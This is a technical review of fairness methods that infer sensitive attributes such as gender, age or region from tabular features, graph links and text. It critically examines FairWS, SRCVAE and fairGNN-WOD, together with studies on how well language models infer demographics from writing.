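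If β is very large, a holds no information. In the earlier example, the encoder gave women and men different means, and the divergence was 0.51 per person. Suppose that knowing gender improves reconstruction by 0.6 per person. The penalty for storing gender in a is β times the divergence, which is 0.005 when β is 0.01 and 0.51 when β is 1. Both are less than 0.6, so storing gender is worthwhile. At $\beta=1.5$ the penalty is 0.77, which exceeds the improvement. The encoder can reduce the penalty by moving the two means closer together, but this makes the groups harder to tell apart. If β is large enough, the best solution is $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ for everybody, so a is pure noise. The model may still store gender in z, because the divergence for z always has a weight of one.

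Zhu and Wang tried values of β up to 5 and found that when β was above 1, a matched the true attribute no better than chance. The journal version tests values only up to 1.5 and reports just a slight decline above 0.5. Both papers recommend values between 0.01 and 0.5.

For Adult, $\beta$ was 0.01, so the loss penalizes information stored in $z$ a hundred times more heavily than information stored in $a$. This encourages the encoder to put into $a$ everything about the relevant features and the label that does not also help to rebuild $x^z$, including exact age and whether the person earns more than $50,000. SRCVAE's latent vector could also absorb the label, and the second vector in FairWS does not prevent this. At $\beta=0.001$, the match with the true attribute was worse than at 0.01, perhaps because $a$ then held even more unrelated information.

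### Penalising information that both vectors share

For any one person, the encoders draw a and z independently. Across people, the two vectors can still be strongly dependent, because both encoders receive $x^r$ and y. For example, if both vectors store "wife", then a predicts z. Wang, Wu and colleagues use a similar pair of vectors in *Towards Fairness with Limited Demographics via Disentangled Learning*, and also point out that maximising the ELBO does not make the two vectors independent.

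FairWS therefore has an optional penalty on the mutual information between a and z. An extra network T, the discriminator, takes a pair of vectors and outputs a number. In each batch it receives true pairs, in which a and z belong to the same person, and shuffled pairs, in which each a is matched with the z of a randomly chosen person. Shuffling destroys any dependence between the vectors but leaves the distribution of each one unchanged. The estimate is

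$$I(a;z)\approx E_{\text{true}}\big[T(a,z)\big]-\log E_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(a,\tilde z)}\big].$$

Suppose both vectors store gender and nothing else, and half of the people are women. True pairs always agree, while shuffled pairs agree half of the time. If T outputs 0 for every pair, the estimate is 0. If T outputs 1 for pairs that agree and 0 for the others, the estimate is $1-\log\frac{e+1}{2}$, or 0.38. The best possible T outputs $\log 2$ for pairs that agree and a very large negative number for the others, which gives the true value of 0.69. A poorly trained T underestimates the dependence, so T is trained to raise the estimate while the encoders are trained to lower it, as with SRCVAE's HGR penalty.

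The penalty discourages storing gender twice, but it is symmetric in a and z, so it doesn't affect which one stores it. It also causes a problem when gender is correlated with the irrelevant features. Suppose half of the people have clerical jobs, and women make up 70% of clerical workers but 30% of everyone else. Even if z stores only occupation and a stores only gender, their mutual information is 0.08 nats. This adds only a small penalty, so a would probably still store gender. But with a stronger correlation, the penalty would push the part of gender that occupation can predict out of a. A classifier trained to be independent of a could then still discriminate through occupation.

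Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CAD-VAE* that strict independence is often unrealistic for this reason, and they add a separate vector for information that the label and the attribute share. On images of digits where colour matched the digit 95% of the time, their model was 86.7% accurate, compared with 74.4% for an earlier model without a shared vector, and had a smaller equalized odds gap (0.141 compared with 0.190). A lender could not simply adopt this method, because training the vectors requires recorded values of the attribute.

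### Training

The published equations are inconsistent about the input to the encoder for a. Both versions first write it as $q_\phi(a\mid x^z,y)$, which would infer gender from the features the user considers irrelevant. The divergence term has $q_\phi(a\mid x^r,y)$ instead, and the encoder in the journal version's implementation section also takes $x^r$ and y, so this must be the intended form.

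However, the encoder for a lacks some useful evidence. Suppose a woman has an advanced degree and works long hours but has a low income. If employers underpay women, that combination is evidence of her gender. The encoder cannot use it, because its input includes her income but not her education or hours.

Training has two stages, and the first three steps repeat until the autoencoder converges:

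1. The encoder for a computes a mean and a standard deviation from $x^r$ and y, and the encoder for z does the same from the whole record. The model then draws both vectors.
2. The three decoders rebuild $x^r$, $x^z$ and y.
3. The optimiser updates the networks to increase $\mathcal{L}$ and, if the penalty is in use, to reduce the estimated mutual information.
4. The finished encoder computes a for everyone in the training data.
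5. A new classifier learns to predict y from $x^r$ and $x^z$, with a penalty on the covariance between its predictions and a.

Step 3 of the published pseudocode updates both encoders and the decoders for $x^r$ and $x^z$, but not the label decoder or the discriminator. This is probably an oversight, since an untrained discriminator would give a meaningless estimate.

The loss in step 5 is the usual cross-entropy plus λ times

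$$\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\Big|\sum_{i}(\hat y_{ij}-\bar y_j)(a_{ik}-\bar a_k)\Big|,$$

where $\hat y_{ij}$ is the predicted probability that person i belongs to class j, and $a_{ik}$ is entry k of that person's vector. As with SRCVAE, the finished classifier needs neither y nor the inferred attribute.

For Adult, the encoders are ordinary three-layer networks, and the decoders have two layers. A graph convolutional network can process $x^r$ if it is a graph, and a convolutional network for text can process it if it is text, without changing the rest of the method.

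### Results on Adult

Zhu and colleagues compared FairWS with a plain classifier, SRCVAE, and a classifier that used the true gender of everyone in the training data to penalise covariance between gender and the predictions. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

| Method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0.856 ± 0.001 | 0.046 ± 0.006 | 0.089 ± 0.005 |
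| Given true gender | 0.845 ± 0.002 | 0.040 ± 0.003 | 0.058 ± 0.004 |
| SRCVAE | 0.834 ± 0.002 | 0.038 ± 0.007 | 0.056 ± 0.013 |
| FairWS, no mutual-information penalty | 0.842 ± 0.004 | 0.024 ± 0.012 | 0.054 ± 0.010 |
| FairWS with the penalty | 0.833 ± 0.006 | 0.013 ± 0.011 | 0.046 ± 0.019 |

Without the penalty, FairWS cut the parity gap by about 40% and lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. Its parity gap was practically the same as SRCVAE's, given how much both varied between runs. The reasons to prefer FairWS over SRCVAE are its slightly higher accuracy and smaller equal opportunity gap.

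Simpler ways of handling the three relevant features did worse. Deleting them reduced accuracy to 0.801 and raised the equal opportunity gap to 0.124. Penalising covariance with the features themselves left the parity gap almost unchanged at 0.088.

FairWS had smaller gaps than the classifier that was given true gender, but that classifier isn't an upper bound, as Zhu and colleagues describe it. They calculate the parity gap from average predicted probabilities, and for an attribute with two values the covariance is that gap (before taking the absolute value) multiplied by a constant. A heavier penalty on true gender would therefore have pushed the gap towards zero, with some loss of accuracy. The 0.058 in the table reflects the chosen weight, and a fair comparison would show the accuracy of both methods at the same gap.

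The effect of the mutual-information penalty is also uncertain. The gaps and accuracy both fell when it was added, but Zhu and Wang also used a different fairness weight (λ was 0.017 without the penalty and 0.01 with it). The two weights are hard to compare because covariance grows with the scale of a, and at $\beta=0.01$ the prior hardly restricts that scale.

The baselines also have problems. The averages for the plain classifier and the classifier given true gender are identical to those Zhao, Dai and colleagues published in the FairRF paper, although the earlier paper tested on 30% of the data and the later one on 25%. This suggests that Zhu and colleagues reused the old figures, in which case the rows of the table come from different test sets. Results also vary between research groups. The FairRF paper reports a parity gap of 0.066 and an equal opportunity gap of 0.025 for its method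 on Adult, but when Wang, Wu and colleagues ran it on a version of Adult with 49,531 people, the gaps were 0.084 and 0.097. The differences between SRCVAE and FairWS are smaller than the differences between these two sets of FairRF results.

### Choosing the relevant features at random

Zhu and colleagues also tested how much the user's choice of relevant features matters. They replaced all three features with randomly chosen ones, replaced one of the original three with an irrelevant feature, or used only the most effective feature.

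| Relevant features | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's choice | 0.842 ± 0.004 | 0.024 ± 0.012 | 0.054 ± 0.010 |
| Random choice | 0.826 ± 0.020 | 0.036 ± 0.015 | 0.057 ± 0.014 |
| One feature swapped | 0.838 ± 0.012 | 0.031 ± 0.021 | 0.059 ± 0.021 |
| Best single feature | 0.841 ± 0.011 | 0.041 ± 0.008 | 0.057 ± 0.010 |

The random choice gave a parity gap of 0.057, against 0.054 for the expert's choice, but this difference is well within the variation between runs. The expert's choice also did better on accuracy and equal opportunity, though those differences are not large compared with the variation either. Zhao, Dai and colleagues ran the same test on FairRF and found that random features gave a smaller parity gap than the expert's choice (0.057 against 0.066) but a larger equal opportunity gap (0.041 against 0.025).

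Both groups conclude that their methods can work with little expert knowledge, but their results may be partly due to luck. If the three features were drawn at random from all twelve in the dataset, there was a 45% chance that they would include marital status or position in the household.

But the parity gap can also shrink without any information about gender. Suppose a classifier gives men an average probability of 0.30 of earning a high income and women 0.12. If a penalty pulls every prediction halfway towards the overall average, the gap falls from 0.18 to 0.09. A penalty on covariance with a can have this effect whenever a contains the label, because it discourages the classifier from predicting the label confidently. With random features, a matched gender clearly less well, yet the parity gap hardly changed. This is hard to explain if the gap shrinks mainly because a contains gender.

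FairRF provides similar evidence. When Zhao, Dai and colleagues let their algorithm weight four features from the Adult dataset, it gave 0.51 to age, 0.49 to type of employer and nothing to position in the household, the feature most closely related to gender. They prove that making predictions uncorrelated with a feature limits the predictions' correlation with gender to at most $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where ρ is the feature's correlation with gender. This limit is 0.999 for age, which rules out almost nothing, and is still 0.81 for position in the household.

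So the test does not show that a lender can do without an expert. The choice of $x^r$ is the only part of FairWS that refers to gender. A lender worried about race would run the same code with a different $x^r$, and if $x^r$ were chosen at random, there would be no reason to interpret $a$ as gender rather than race. A useful control would replace $a$ with a vector that predicts the label but is known to be unrelated to gender. If the parity gap fell just as far, the inferred attribute would not explain the drop.

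The feature test also used FairWS without the mutual-information penalty, but a bad list could do the most harm when the penalty is included. If position in the household is in $x^z$, z has to store much of gender to rebuild it, and the penalty then pushes gender out of a.

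## What graph structure reveals and how an autoencoder uses it

On the Adult dataset, FairWS had to infer gender from three columns of a table. A lender with records of payments between its customers might also infer sensitive attributes from those links, because people tend to have links to others of their own age, region or background. How much the links reveal depends on how strong that tendency is and on whether anything in the data ties the resulting groups to a particular attribute.

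### How neighbours shift the odds

Suppose half of a lender's customers are over 50, and 80% of each customer's payment links lead to someone in the same age group. A new applicant has links to three customers, and the lender happens to know that all three are over 50. Without the links, the odds that the applicant is over 50 are 1 to 1. For an applicant over 50, any given link has an 80% chance of leading to another person over 50. For a younger applicant the chance is 20%. By Bayes' rule each of these neighbours multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, which is 4:

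$$1\times4\times4\times4=64.$$

Odds of 64 to 1 correspond to a probability of 98.5%. If one of the three neighbours is younger, that neighbour divides the odds by 4 instead of multiplying them by 4, and the probability falls to 80%. If the homophily rate is 60% instead of 80%, three neighbours over 50 give a probability of only 77%.

The multiplication treats the neighbours as independent pieces of evidence, which they often aren't. If all three work at the applicant's firm, and the firm mostly employs older people, together they provide little more evidence than one neighbour would.

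A homophily rate also means little unless it is compared with the rate random linking would produce. In the basketball data that Dai and Wang collected, 73% of links join players from the same nationality group, but almost three quarters of the players are American, so random linking would produce 61%. If American and overseas players have the same number of links on average, half of an overseas player's links lead to other overseas players, compared with 18% of an American's. One overseas neighbour then raises the probability that a player is from overseas from 27% to 50%, and three raise it to 88%. Region is much easier to infer in the Pokec social network. In the second sample, 96% of links stay within a region, while random linking would produce 59%.

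Links can help infer a person's group even when the neighbours' groups are unknown, as long as the neighbours' features correlate with group. Suppose 55% of people in one region and 45% in another list football as a hobby. Guessing a person's region from their own answer is right 55% of the time. Users in the first Pokec sample have 26 links on average. If 95% of those links stay within the region, the share of football fans among a person's neighbours will be around 54.5% in one region and 45.5% in the other, and a guess based on that share is right about 68% of the time. Graph convolutional networks (GCNs) compute similar averages in every layer, so they can turn a weak signal in the features into a fairly strong one.

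Dai and Wang's experiments provide some indirect evidence that links alone contain information about the sensitive attribute. They added vectors from DeepWalk, an algorithm that learns a vector for each person from the pattern of links alone, to a network that had used only personal features. The demographic parity gap between regions rose from 3.8 to 6.9 percentage points in the first Pokec sample and from 3.3 to 8.7 in the second, so the added vectors must have contained information related to region. However, the network was predicting people's field of work, so the result does not show how accurately one could guess region itself.

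### When nobody's group is known

Suppose six customers form two triangles, in which everybody has a payment link to the other two, and a single payment joins one triangle to the other. Assume that two people from the same group have a link with probability 0.8 and two people from different groups with probability 0.2. If each triangle is a group, the probability of the links and gaps among all 15 pairs is

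$$0.8^6\times0.2\times0.8^8\approx0.0088.$$

If all six belong to one group, the probability of these links is about 0.0000005. The links therefore favour the division into triangles very strongly. But the probability is 0.0088 whether the left triangle is the older group or the right one, because the calculation depends only on who shares a group with whom. More data of the same kind, even from ten million customers, would make the division into two groups very reliable but would not show which group is older.

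Knowing the ages of a few customers would show which group is which, as would a feature with an obvious relation to age, such as a monthly pension payment. Swapped labels don't matter for a fairness penalty, though, because a classifier that treats two groups equally does so whatever the groups are called.

More seriously, the groups may have nothing to do with age. The triangles could be two families, two workplaces or two towns. When links depend on several attributes, the division that best explains them will usually follow the attribute with the strongest homophily. An expert can tell from the heading "position in the household" that a column relates to gender, but a payment link has no heading to show which attribute it reflects.

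### The variational graph autoencoder

Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced the variational graph autoencoder in 2016. Write $A_{ij}=1$ if persons i and j have a link and 0 otherwise, and X for everybody's features. The encoder is a GCN that takes A and X and puts out a mean and a standard deviation for each person, so a person's latent vector $z_i$ depends on the neighbours' features as well as the person's own. The decoder has no weights at all. It takes the inner product of two people's vectors and converts it into the probability of a link:

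$$p(A_{ij}=1\mid z_i,z_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i^\top z_j}}.$$

Training maximises the ELBO, with the links as the data to reconstruct:

$$E_{q_\phi(Z\mid X,A)}\big[\log p(A\mid Z)\big]-\sum_i D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z_i\mid X,A)\,\|\,p(z_i)\big).$$

For the six customers, the encoder could place one triangle at $(1.5, 0)$ and the other at $(-1.5, 0)$. Two people in the same triangle then have an inner product of 2.25 and a link probability of 0.90, and two people in different triangles have −2.25 and 0.10. Changing the sign of every vector, or rotating all the vectors by the same angle, changes neither these probabilities nor the vectors' density under the standard normal prior. The ambiguity over names is therefore worse in the autoencoder, because no particular dimension of z has to correspond to the division between the triangles.

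In real graphs, nearly all pairs of nodes lack a link. The first Pokec sample has about one link per 2,600 pairs, so a decoder could reconstruct A quite well by predicting "no link" for every pair. Kipf and Welling address this by giving the existing links more weight or by including only a sample of the unlinked pairs in training.

The inner product also builds homophily into the model. A vector's inner product with itself is never negative, so two people with identical vectors always have a link probability of at least one half. Suppose most payments in a lender's records are between husbands and wives. Men would then be linked mostly to women, but a latent vector that encoded only gender would predict links between people of the same gender. The autoencoder would do better by giving each couple similar vectors, which hides gender.

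Researchers have used this architecture to remove sensitive information as well as to infer it. *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck* (2024) presents GRAFair, a variational graph autoencoder whose objective balances keeping the latent vectors useful against limiting the sensitive information they contain. GRAFair avoids adversarial training because it tends to be unstable.

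### FairWS on credit records

Zhu and colleagues tested FairWS on the Credit Defaulter graph, which has 30,000 people and age as the sensitive attribute. The relevant features $x^r$ are each person's links, and the personal features make up $x^z$. FairWS rebuilds a person's links from that person's $a$ and $z$, as it does any other relevant feature, without a special decoder for links.

Despite the name, the task is to predict whether someone is married. Older people are more likely to be married, so demographic parity would require the classifier to ignore a real difference between age groups. The links join people with similar purchase and payment records. Zhu and colleagues justify these links partly by saying that people of similar age may have common friends, but the graph contains no friendships. The experiment tests whether a model can infer age from spending habits encoded as links.

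They trained on 2,000 people and obtained these results:

| Method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0.731 ± 0.001 | 0.159 ± 0.001 | 0.101 ± 0.001 |
| Given true age | 0.713 ± 0.006 | 0.137 ± 0.002 | 0.087 ± 0.003 |
| Links deleted | 0.674 ± 0.002 | 0.148 ± 0.003 | 0.092 ± 0.001 |
| SRCVAE | 0.712 ± 0.016 | 0.147 ± 0.009 | 0.089 ± 0.021 |
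| FairWS, no mutual-information penalty | 0.720 ± 0.012 | 0.145 ± 0.016 | 0.087 ± 0.010 |
| FairWS with the penalty | 0.719 ± 0.028 | 0.145 ± 0.019 | 0.074 ± 0.011 |

The gain in fairness is small. Without the mutual-information penalty, FairWS reduced the parity and equal opportunity gaps by 1.4 percentage points each and lost about one point of accuracy. The reduction in the equal opportunity gap is smaller than the standard deviation. The parity gap fell by 14%, compared with about 40% on Adult. Adding the penalty reduced the parity gap further, to 7.4 points, but did not change the equal opportunity gap.

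Poor inference of age may not explain FairWS's parity gap of 8.7 points, because the classifier that was given everyone's true age had the same gap. A stronger fairness weight might have reduced both gaps. The weights are again hard to compare between the two versions of FairWS. The appendix of Zhu and colleagues' preprint lists λ as 0.012 without the mutual-information penalty and 0.00042 with it.

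Deleting the links lowered accuracy by almost six points but only reduced the parity gap from 10.1 to 9.2 points. Most of the difference between age groups therefore seems to come from the personal features, which FairWS assumes are nearly independent of age. If that assumption fails, *a* lacks some information about age that the classifier can still use.

Some of the comparisons are unreliable, because the baselines changed between the preprint and the journal version while the FairWS figures stayed the same. In the preprint, the classifier without links had an accuracy of 0.576 and a parity gap of 0.041. FairRF, the earlier method that uses relevant features directly, went from a parity gap of 0.008 and an accuracy of 0.561 to 0.106 and 0.682. The journal article still describes FairRF as fairer on this dataset, although its own table now gives FairRF a larger gap than the plain classifier.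 (The preprint also attributes the averages to five runs and the journal article to three.)

### One yes-or-no variable behind the whole graph

Later methods were designed for graphs from the start. In *Towards Fair Graph Learning without Demographic Information*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) use a VAE with separate latent variables for information about the sensitive attribute and information about the label. This is meant to keep the label from interfering with the inferred attribute, which can happen in FairWS because its vector a can absorb the label. They also add a regulariser that estimates the classifier's unfairness during training without any recorded attribute, and they report better fairness and predictions on three graph datasets. This estimate presumably has to rely on the inferred attribute, in which case a classifier could appear fair by this estimate and still be unfair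 to the real groups.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *fairGNN-WOD*, chose a more restrictive model. They assume that the sensitive attribute S has two values and that the graph arises as follows:

$$P(Z,S,X,A)=P(Z)\,P(S\mid Z)\,P(A\mid S)\,P(X\mid S,A).$$

Each person first gets a latent vector Z from a standard normal distribution, and Z determines the probability that the person belongs to one group or the other. The links A then depend only on everybody's groups, and the features X on the groups and the links. One encoder maps the features and links to Z, another maps Z to S, and the bound is

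$$\begin{aligned}\log P(X,A)\ge{}&E_{q_\phi(Z\mid X,A)}\Big[E_{q_\psi(S\mid Z)}\big[\log P(A\mid S)+\log P(X\mid S,A)\big]\\&-D_{KL}\big(q_\psi(S\mid Z)\,\|\,P(S\mid Z)\big)\Big]-D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(Z\mid X,A)\,\|\,P(Z)\big).\end{aligned}$$

An additional HGR penalty discourages dependence between Z and the label.

Z can affect the decoders only through S, so the model has to explain each person's links with a single yes-or-no value. (The middle KL term adds little, because the model can reduce it to zero by making the two distributions of S given Z identical.) The bound is highest when S is the two-way division of people that best explains the links and features together.

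For Pokec, that division is very probably region, since about 95% of links are between users in the same region. Region is also the sensitive attribute used in the experiments, which makes Pokec a favourable test. The profiles also include gender and age, but a company worried about gender that ran the same code on the same data would probably get region again, because the objective refers to neither attribute. SRCVAE and FairWS at least rely on an expert to identify which features matter. Group-Free, an earlier method, uses homophily to reduce inequality without defining groups. *fairGNN-WOD* criticises it because nothing guarantees that the groups it uncovers match the attribute of interest, but the same criticism applies to fairGNN-WOD.

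Choosing a binary S also goes against the advice of Grari and colleagues, who made their latent variable a vector so it could represent several hidden causes at once, such as age and region.

### Channels, a mask and a penalty

Once the VAE has assigned everyone a value of S, its weights stay fixed. Otherwise, the classifier might reduce its measured unfairness by moving people between groups. The second stage then trains a graph neural network to predict the label.

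Many fair graph methods try to remove everything related to the sensitive attribute from a person's representation. Wang, Liu and colleagues object that this also removes useful information. Having attended a girls' school, for instance, reveals gender, but the school may also say something about a job applicant's education. They therefore split the representation into several channels, so that they can treat the part related to S separately:

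1. A small network takes the features of two linked people and gives the link a weight for each channel. The weights add up to one. A link between two colleagues might get 0.7 in one channel and 0.3 in another.
2. Each channel runs its own graph convolution, in which a neighbour counts in proportion to the link's weight in that channel.
3. A discriminator predicts the inferred S from each channel, to find out which ones contain it.
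4. A trainable mask m multiplies the entries of the channels related to S, and the classifier uses the masked result.
5. A penalty on $|\text{Cov}(S,\hat y)|$ discourages predictions that differ between the inferred groups.

Since S is binary, the penalty in step 5 acts directly on the demographic parity gap between the inferred groups. It does not guarantee that the mask has removed S from the representation, because the classifier could receive information about S and not use it.

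The channels are supposed to be independent of each other, and the term meant to ensure this doesn't do so. With $k_c$ for everybody's vectors in channel c, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_I=-\sum_{c_1<c_2}\text{MMD}^2(k_{c_1},k_{c_2}).$$

Because of the minus sign, training maximises the MMD, which pushes the channels' distributions apart. The paper argues that this makes the channels independent, but dissimilarity and independence are unrelated. Suppose two channels both store gender, as 0 for women and 1 for men in equal numbers. Their distributions are identical, so the MMD is zero. With the kernel $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, adding 10 to every entry of the second channel raises the squared MMD to 1.61. This is a large improvement in $\mathcal{L}_I$, although each channel still reveals the other exactly. The squared MMD approaches its upper limit of 2 when each channel gives everybody the same vector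 and the two channels' vectors are far apart, in which case neither channel contains any information.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also mention penalising mutual information between the link weights of different channels, which would be closer to what they need. Their final objective does not include such a term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_P+\alpha\mathcal{L}_I+\alpha\mathcal{L}_D+\beta\mathcal{L}_F.$$

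Here $\mathcal{L}_P$ is the prediction error, $\mathcal{L}_F$ is the covariance penalty, and $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the discriminator's error summed over all channels. If minimising $\mathcal{L}_D$ updates the channels as well as the discriminator, it trains every channel to predict S, but the method requires S to end up in only one.

### Results on Credit and Pokec

The experiments used a version of the credit graph, again with age as the sensitive attribute, and two Pokec networks. The table compares fairGNN-WOD with a plain GCN and with the competing method that had the smallest parity gap on each graph. On the second Pokec network this was Reckoner, which trains two models that share knowledge and adds learnable noise. The score is accuracy for Credit and AUC for Pokec, where AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

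| Dataset | Method | Score | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | GCN | 0.781 ± 0.016 | 0.117 ± 0.013 | 0.096 ± 0.017 |
| Credit | FairRF | 0.735 ± 0.007 | 0.067 ± 0.017 | 0.057 ± 0.018 |
| Credit | fairGNN-WOD | 0.754 ± 0.052 | 0.036 ± 0.015 | 0.027 ± 0.013 |
| Pokec-z | GCN | 0.699 ± 0.024 | 0.075 ± 0.025 | 0.062 ± 0.013 |
| Pokec-z | FairRF | 0.690 ± 0.014 | 0.032 ± 0.012 | 0.034 ± 0.012 |
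| Pokec-z | fairGNN-WOD | 0.703 ± 0.041 | 0.028 ± 0.013 | 0.029 ± 0.015 |
| Pokec-n | GCN | 0.689 ± 0.015 | 0.084 ± 0.013 | 0.078 ± 0.019 |
| Pokec-n | Reckoner | 0.675 ± 0.028 | 0.042 ± 0.008 | 0.052 ± 0.011 |
| Pokec-n | fairGNN-WOD | 0.691 ± 0.024 | 0.028 ± 0.013 | 0.038 ± 0.014 |

Compared with the plain GCN, fairGNN-WOD reduced the parity gap by more than 60% on all three graphs. Its advantage over FairRF on Pokec-z was well within the variation between runs.

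The accuracy and F1 score reported for fairGNN-WOD on Credit are inconsistent. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by that same quantity plus the number of errors. With an accuracy of 0.754, errors make up 0.246 of all cases and true positives at most 0.754, so F1 cannot exceed 1.508/1.754, or about 0.860, and it reaches that limit only if the classifier gets every negative case wrong. The paper reports an F1 of 0.861, so at least one of the two figures must be slightly off. If they are roughly correct, the classifier recognises almost none of the negative cases. A classifier that gave nearly everyone a positive prediction would show this pattern, and its fairness gaps would automatically be small.

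The Pokec results look more solid because the AUC did not fall, but they lack an important comparison with a network that ignores the links. Dai and Wang's features-only network had an AUC of 0.713 on Pokec-z, a parity gap of 0.038 and an equal opportunity gap of 0.022, about as good as fairGNN-WOD. On Pokec-n it had an AUC of 0.682 and a parity gap of 0.033, though its equal opportunity gap was larger, at 0.071. These are separate experiments, and their set-ups must differ somehow, since Dai and Wang's plain GCN reached an AUC of 0.772 on Pokec-z and the one in *fairGNN-WOD* only 0.699. Still, if a company can get most of the improvement by leaving out the links, it has little reason to infer anything from them unless the method also keeps the extra accuracy that links provide.

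Wang, Liu and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. Without the covariance penalty, fairness became much worse and predictions hardly changed. Replacing the channels with a single representation made predictions worse and had no obvious effect on fairness. They removed $\mathcal{L}_I$ and $\mathcal{L}_D$ along with the channels, so the result can't show whether the independence term helps.

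The fairness gain thus comes mainly from penalizing differences between the inferred groups, and on Pokec this penalty also reduced the gap between the true regions. This suggests that the inferred S is related to region, as expected from the high homophily. *fairGNN-WOD* describes its proxy as highly correlated with the true attribute but does not report the correlation.

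## What text reveals and how an autoencoder uses it

Unlike payment links, messages contain words that people and language models can interpret. Suppose an applicant writes to the lender, "My husband and I need a loan for the nursery." The self-description "my husband" makes it very likely that the writer is a woman, and the topic, a nursery, suggests an age between about 20 and 45. Style, such as spelling, formality and sentence length, can also hint at age or background.

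A message can reveal personal attributes that its writer never states. In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), the writer complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, mentions a crowded mall before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), and remembers watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. The writer probably lives in Doha and is about 28 to 33 years old. *Beyond PII* (2025) points out that tools for masking names and cities do little against indirect clues such as landmarks.

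### How much a language model can infer

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) used adversarial training to try to remove information about the author's demographics from representations of short texts. More recent studies measure how much of this information a text reveals.

A single comment reveals fairly little. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted over a million Reddit comments into vectors and trained simple classifiers to predict commenters' self-reported attributes. They measured improvement in macro-F1, the average of the two groups' F1 scores, over always guessing the larger group. The average improvement was 0.254 for gender, 0.248 for living in the US and 0.242 for being under 25. If the two groups are equally large, always guessing one group scores 0.33, so the gender classifier scored about 0.59, compared with 0.50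 for a coin flip. The study also concentrated on forums where early tests were promising, so a typical comment may reveal even less.

A forum's topic was a poor guide to what its comments revealed. Gender was not especially easy to predict in forums about feminism. It was easier to predict in forums about personal finance, partly because people there describe their circumstances, sometimes in phrases like "I'm a single male". A lender's messages probably resemble the finance forums in this respect.

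Weak clues add up over many messages. If a guess based on each message were right 59% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote over 25 messages would be right about 82% of the time, and over 101 messages about 97%. One person's messages repeat the same habits and topics, so the real gain is smaller.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole histories of 208 users from the same Reddit collection, 93,591 comments in total, after removing direct statements of age or sex. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, inferred sex correctly for 88.5% of users and age for 80.8%. The age figure is generous because any suitable range that contained the true age counted as correct. A simpler method that puts a user's whole history into one prompt reached 93.8% for sex but failed on seven users whose histories were too long.

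GraphProfiler also lists the comments behind each inference, typically about 3% of a user's history. These were often about work, schooling, money, culture or relationships. For 30 users with correct inferences, Khan and colleagues deleted the listed comments and reran the method. It was still right in 73% of cases, compared with 88% when they deleted the same number of random comments. A lender that cut the most revealing passages from its messages would therefore leave much of the information in place.

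Writing style can be a misleading clue to a writer's age. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six language models three short exam answers about happiness and asked which came from a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy had written the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of the answers correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol 63% and DeepSeek V4 only 23%, compared with 33% for random matching. DeepSeek attributed the boy's answer to an adult in 90% of trials, and its average stated confidence across the task was 88%. When the models had to estimate his age without a list of options, none was right more than a third of the time.

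Lee chose the texts because they contradict the stereotype, so these figures are not typical error rates. But people also write formally to lenders. A model that treats formality as a sign of age would classify young applicants who write formally as older, and a fairness penalty based on its guesses would not protect them properly. Adding a sentence to remind the model that writers may adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy to 84% but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models.

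### From a message to a latent vector

A VAE needs a fixed number of inputs, while messages vary in length. A convolutional encoder handles this as follows:

1. It replaces each word with an embedding, a vector that training has placed near the vectors of words with similar uses.
2. Filters slide along the message. Each filter multiplies the embeddings of a few adjacent words by its weights and adds up the results.
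3. For each filter, the encoder keeps the largest result from anywhere in the message. These numbers form a vector h whose length does not depend on the length of the message.
4. Further layers compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from h, and the encoder draws z as usual.

In a toy version of step 2, the embedding of "my" is (1, 0), that of "husband" is (0, 1) and that of "car" is (0, 0). A filter with weights (1, 0) for the first word and (0, 1) for the second gives 2 for "my husband" and 1 for "my car". Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and training determines the filter's weights.

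A transformer encoder replaces the filters with attention, which updates each word's vector using a weighted average of the vectors of all words in the message. It can connect "she" with "my wife" several sentences earlier, which a filter covering three words cannot do.

### Rebuilding a vector

FairWS uses a two-layer convolutional network for text. Its decoder receives a, the sensitive vector, and z, but does not write a review. It outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over $x^r$, which must therefore be a vector of numbers. For a vector of length d, the reconstruction term is

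$$\log p_\theta(x^r\mid a,z)=-\frac{\|x^r-\mu_\theta(a,z)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac d2\log(2\pi\sigma^2),$$

so training mainly reduces the squared distance between the true vector and the rebuilt one.

Zhu and colleagues do not specify which vector represents a review. For two competing methods they used the average of pretrained word embeddings, and they may have done the same here. If the vector to be reconstructed instead came from a network trained with the decoder, that network could output the same vector for every review. Reconstruction would then be perfect, and *a* would contain no information about the text.

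An average of embeddings discards word order and depends largely on topic. Messages to a lender might differ most in whether they are complaints, questions about repayments or requests for new loans. The latent vectors would encode these differences first because encoding them reduces the squared distance most. Gender would affect the latent vectors only to the extent that it changes the average.

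If a latent vector does not improve reconstruction enough, training can end in posterior collapse, with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ for everyone. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derive that this happens when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the data vary most. If the text vectors have a variance of 0.5 in that direction, collapse occurs with a decoder variance of 1 but not 0.1.

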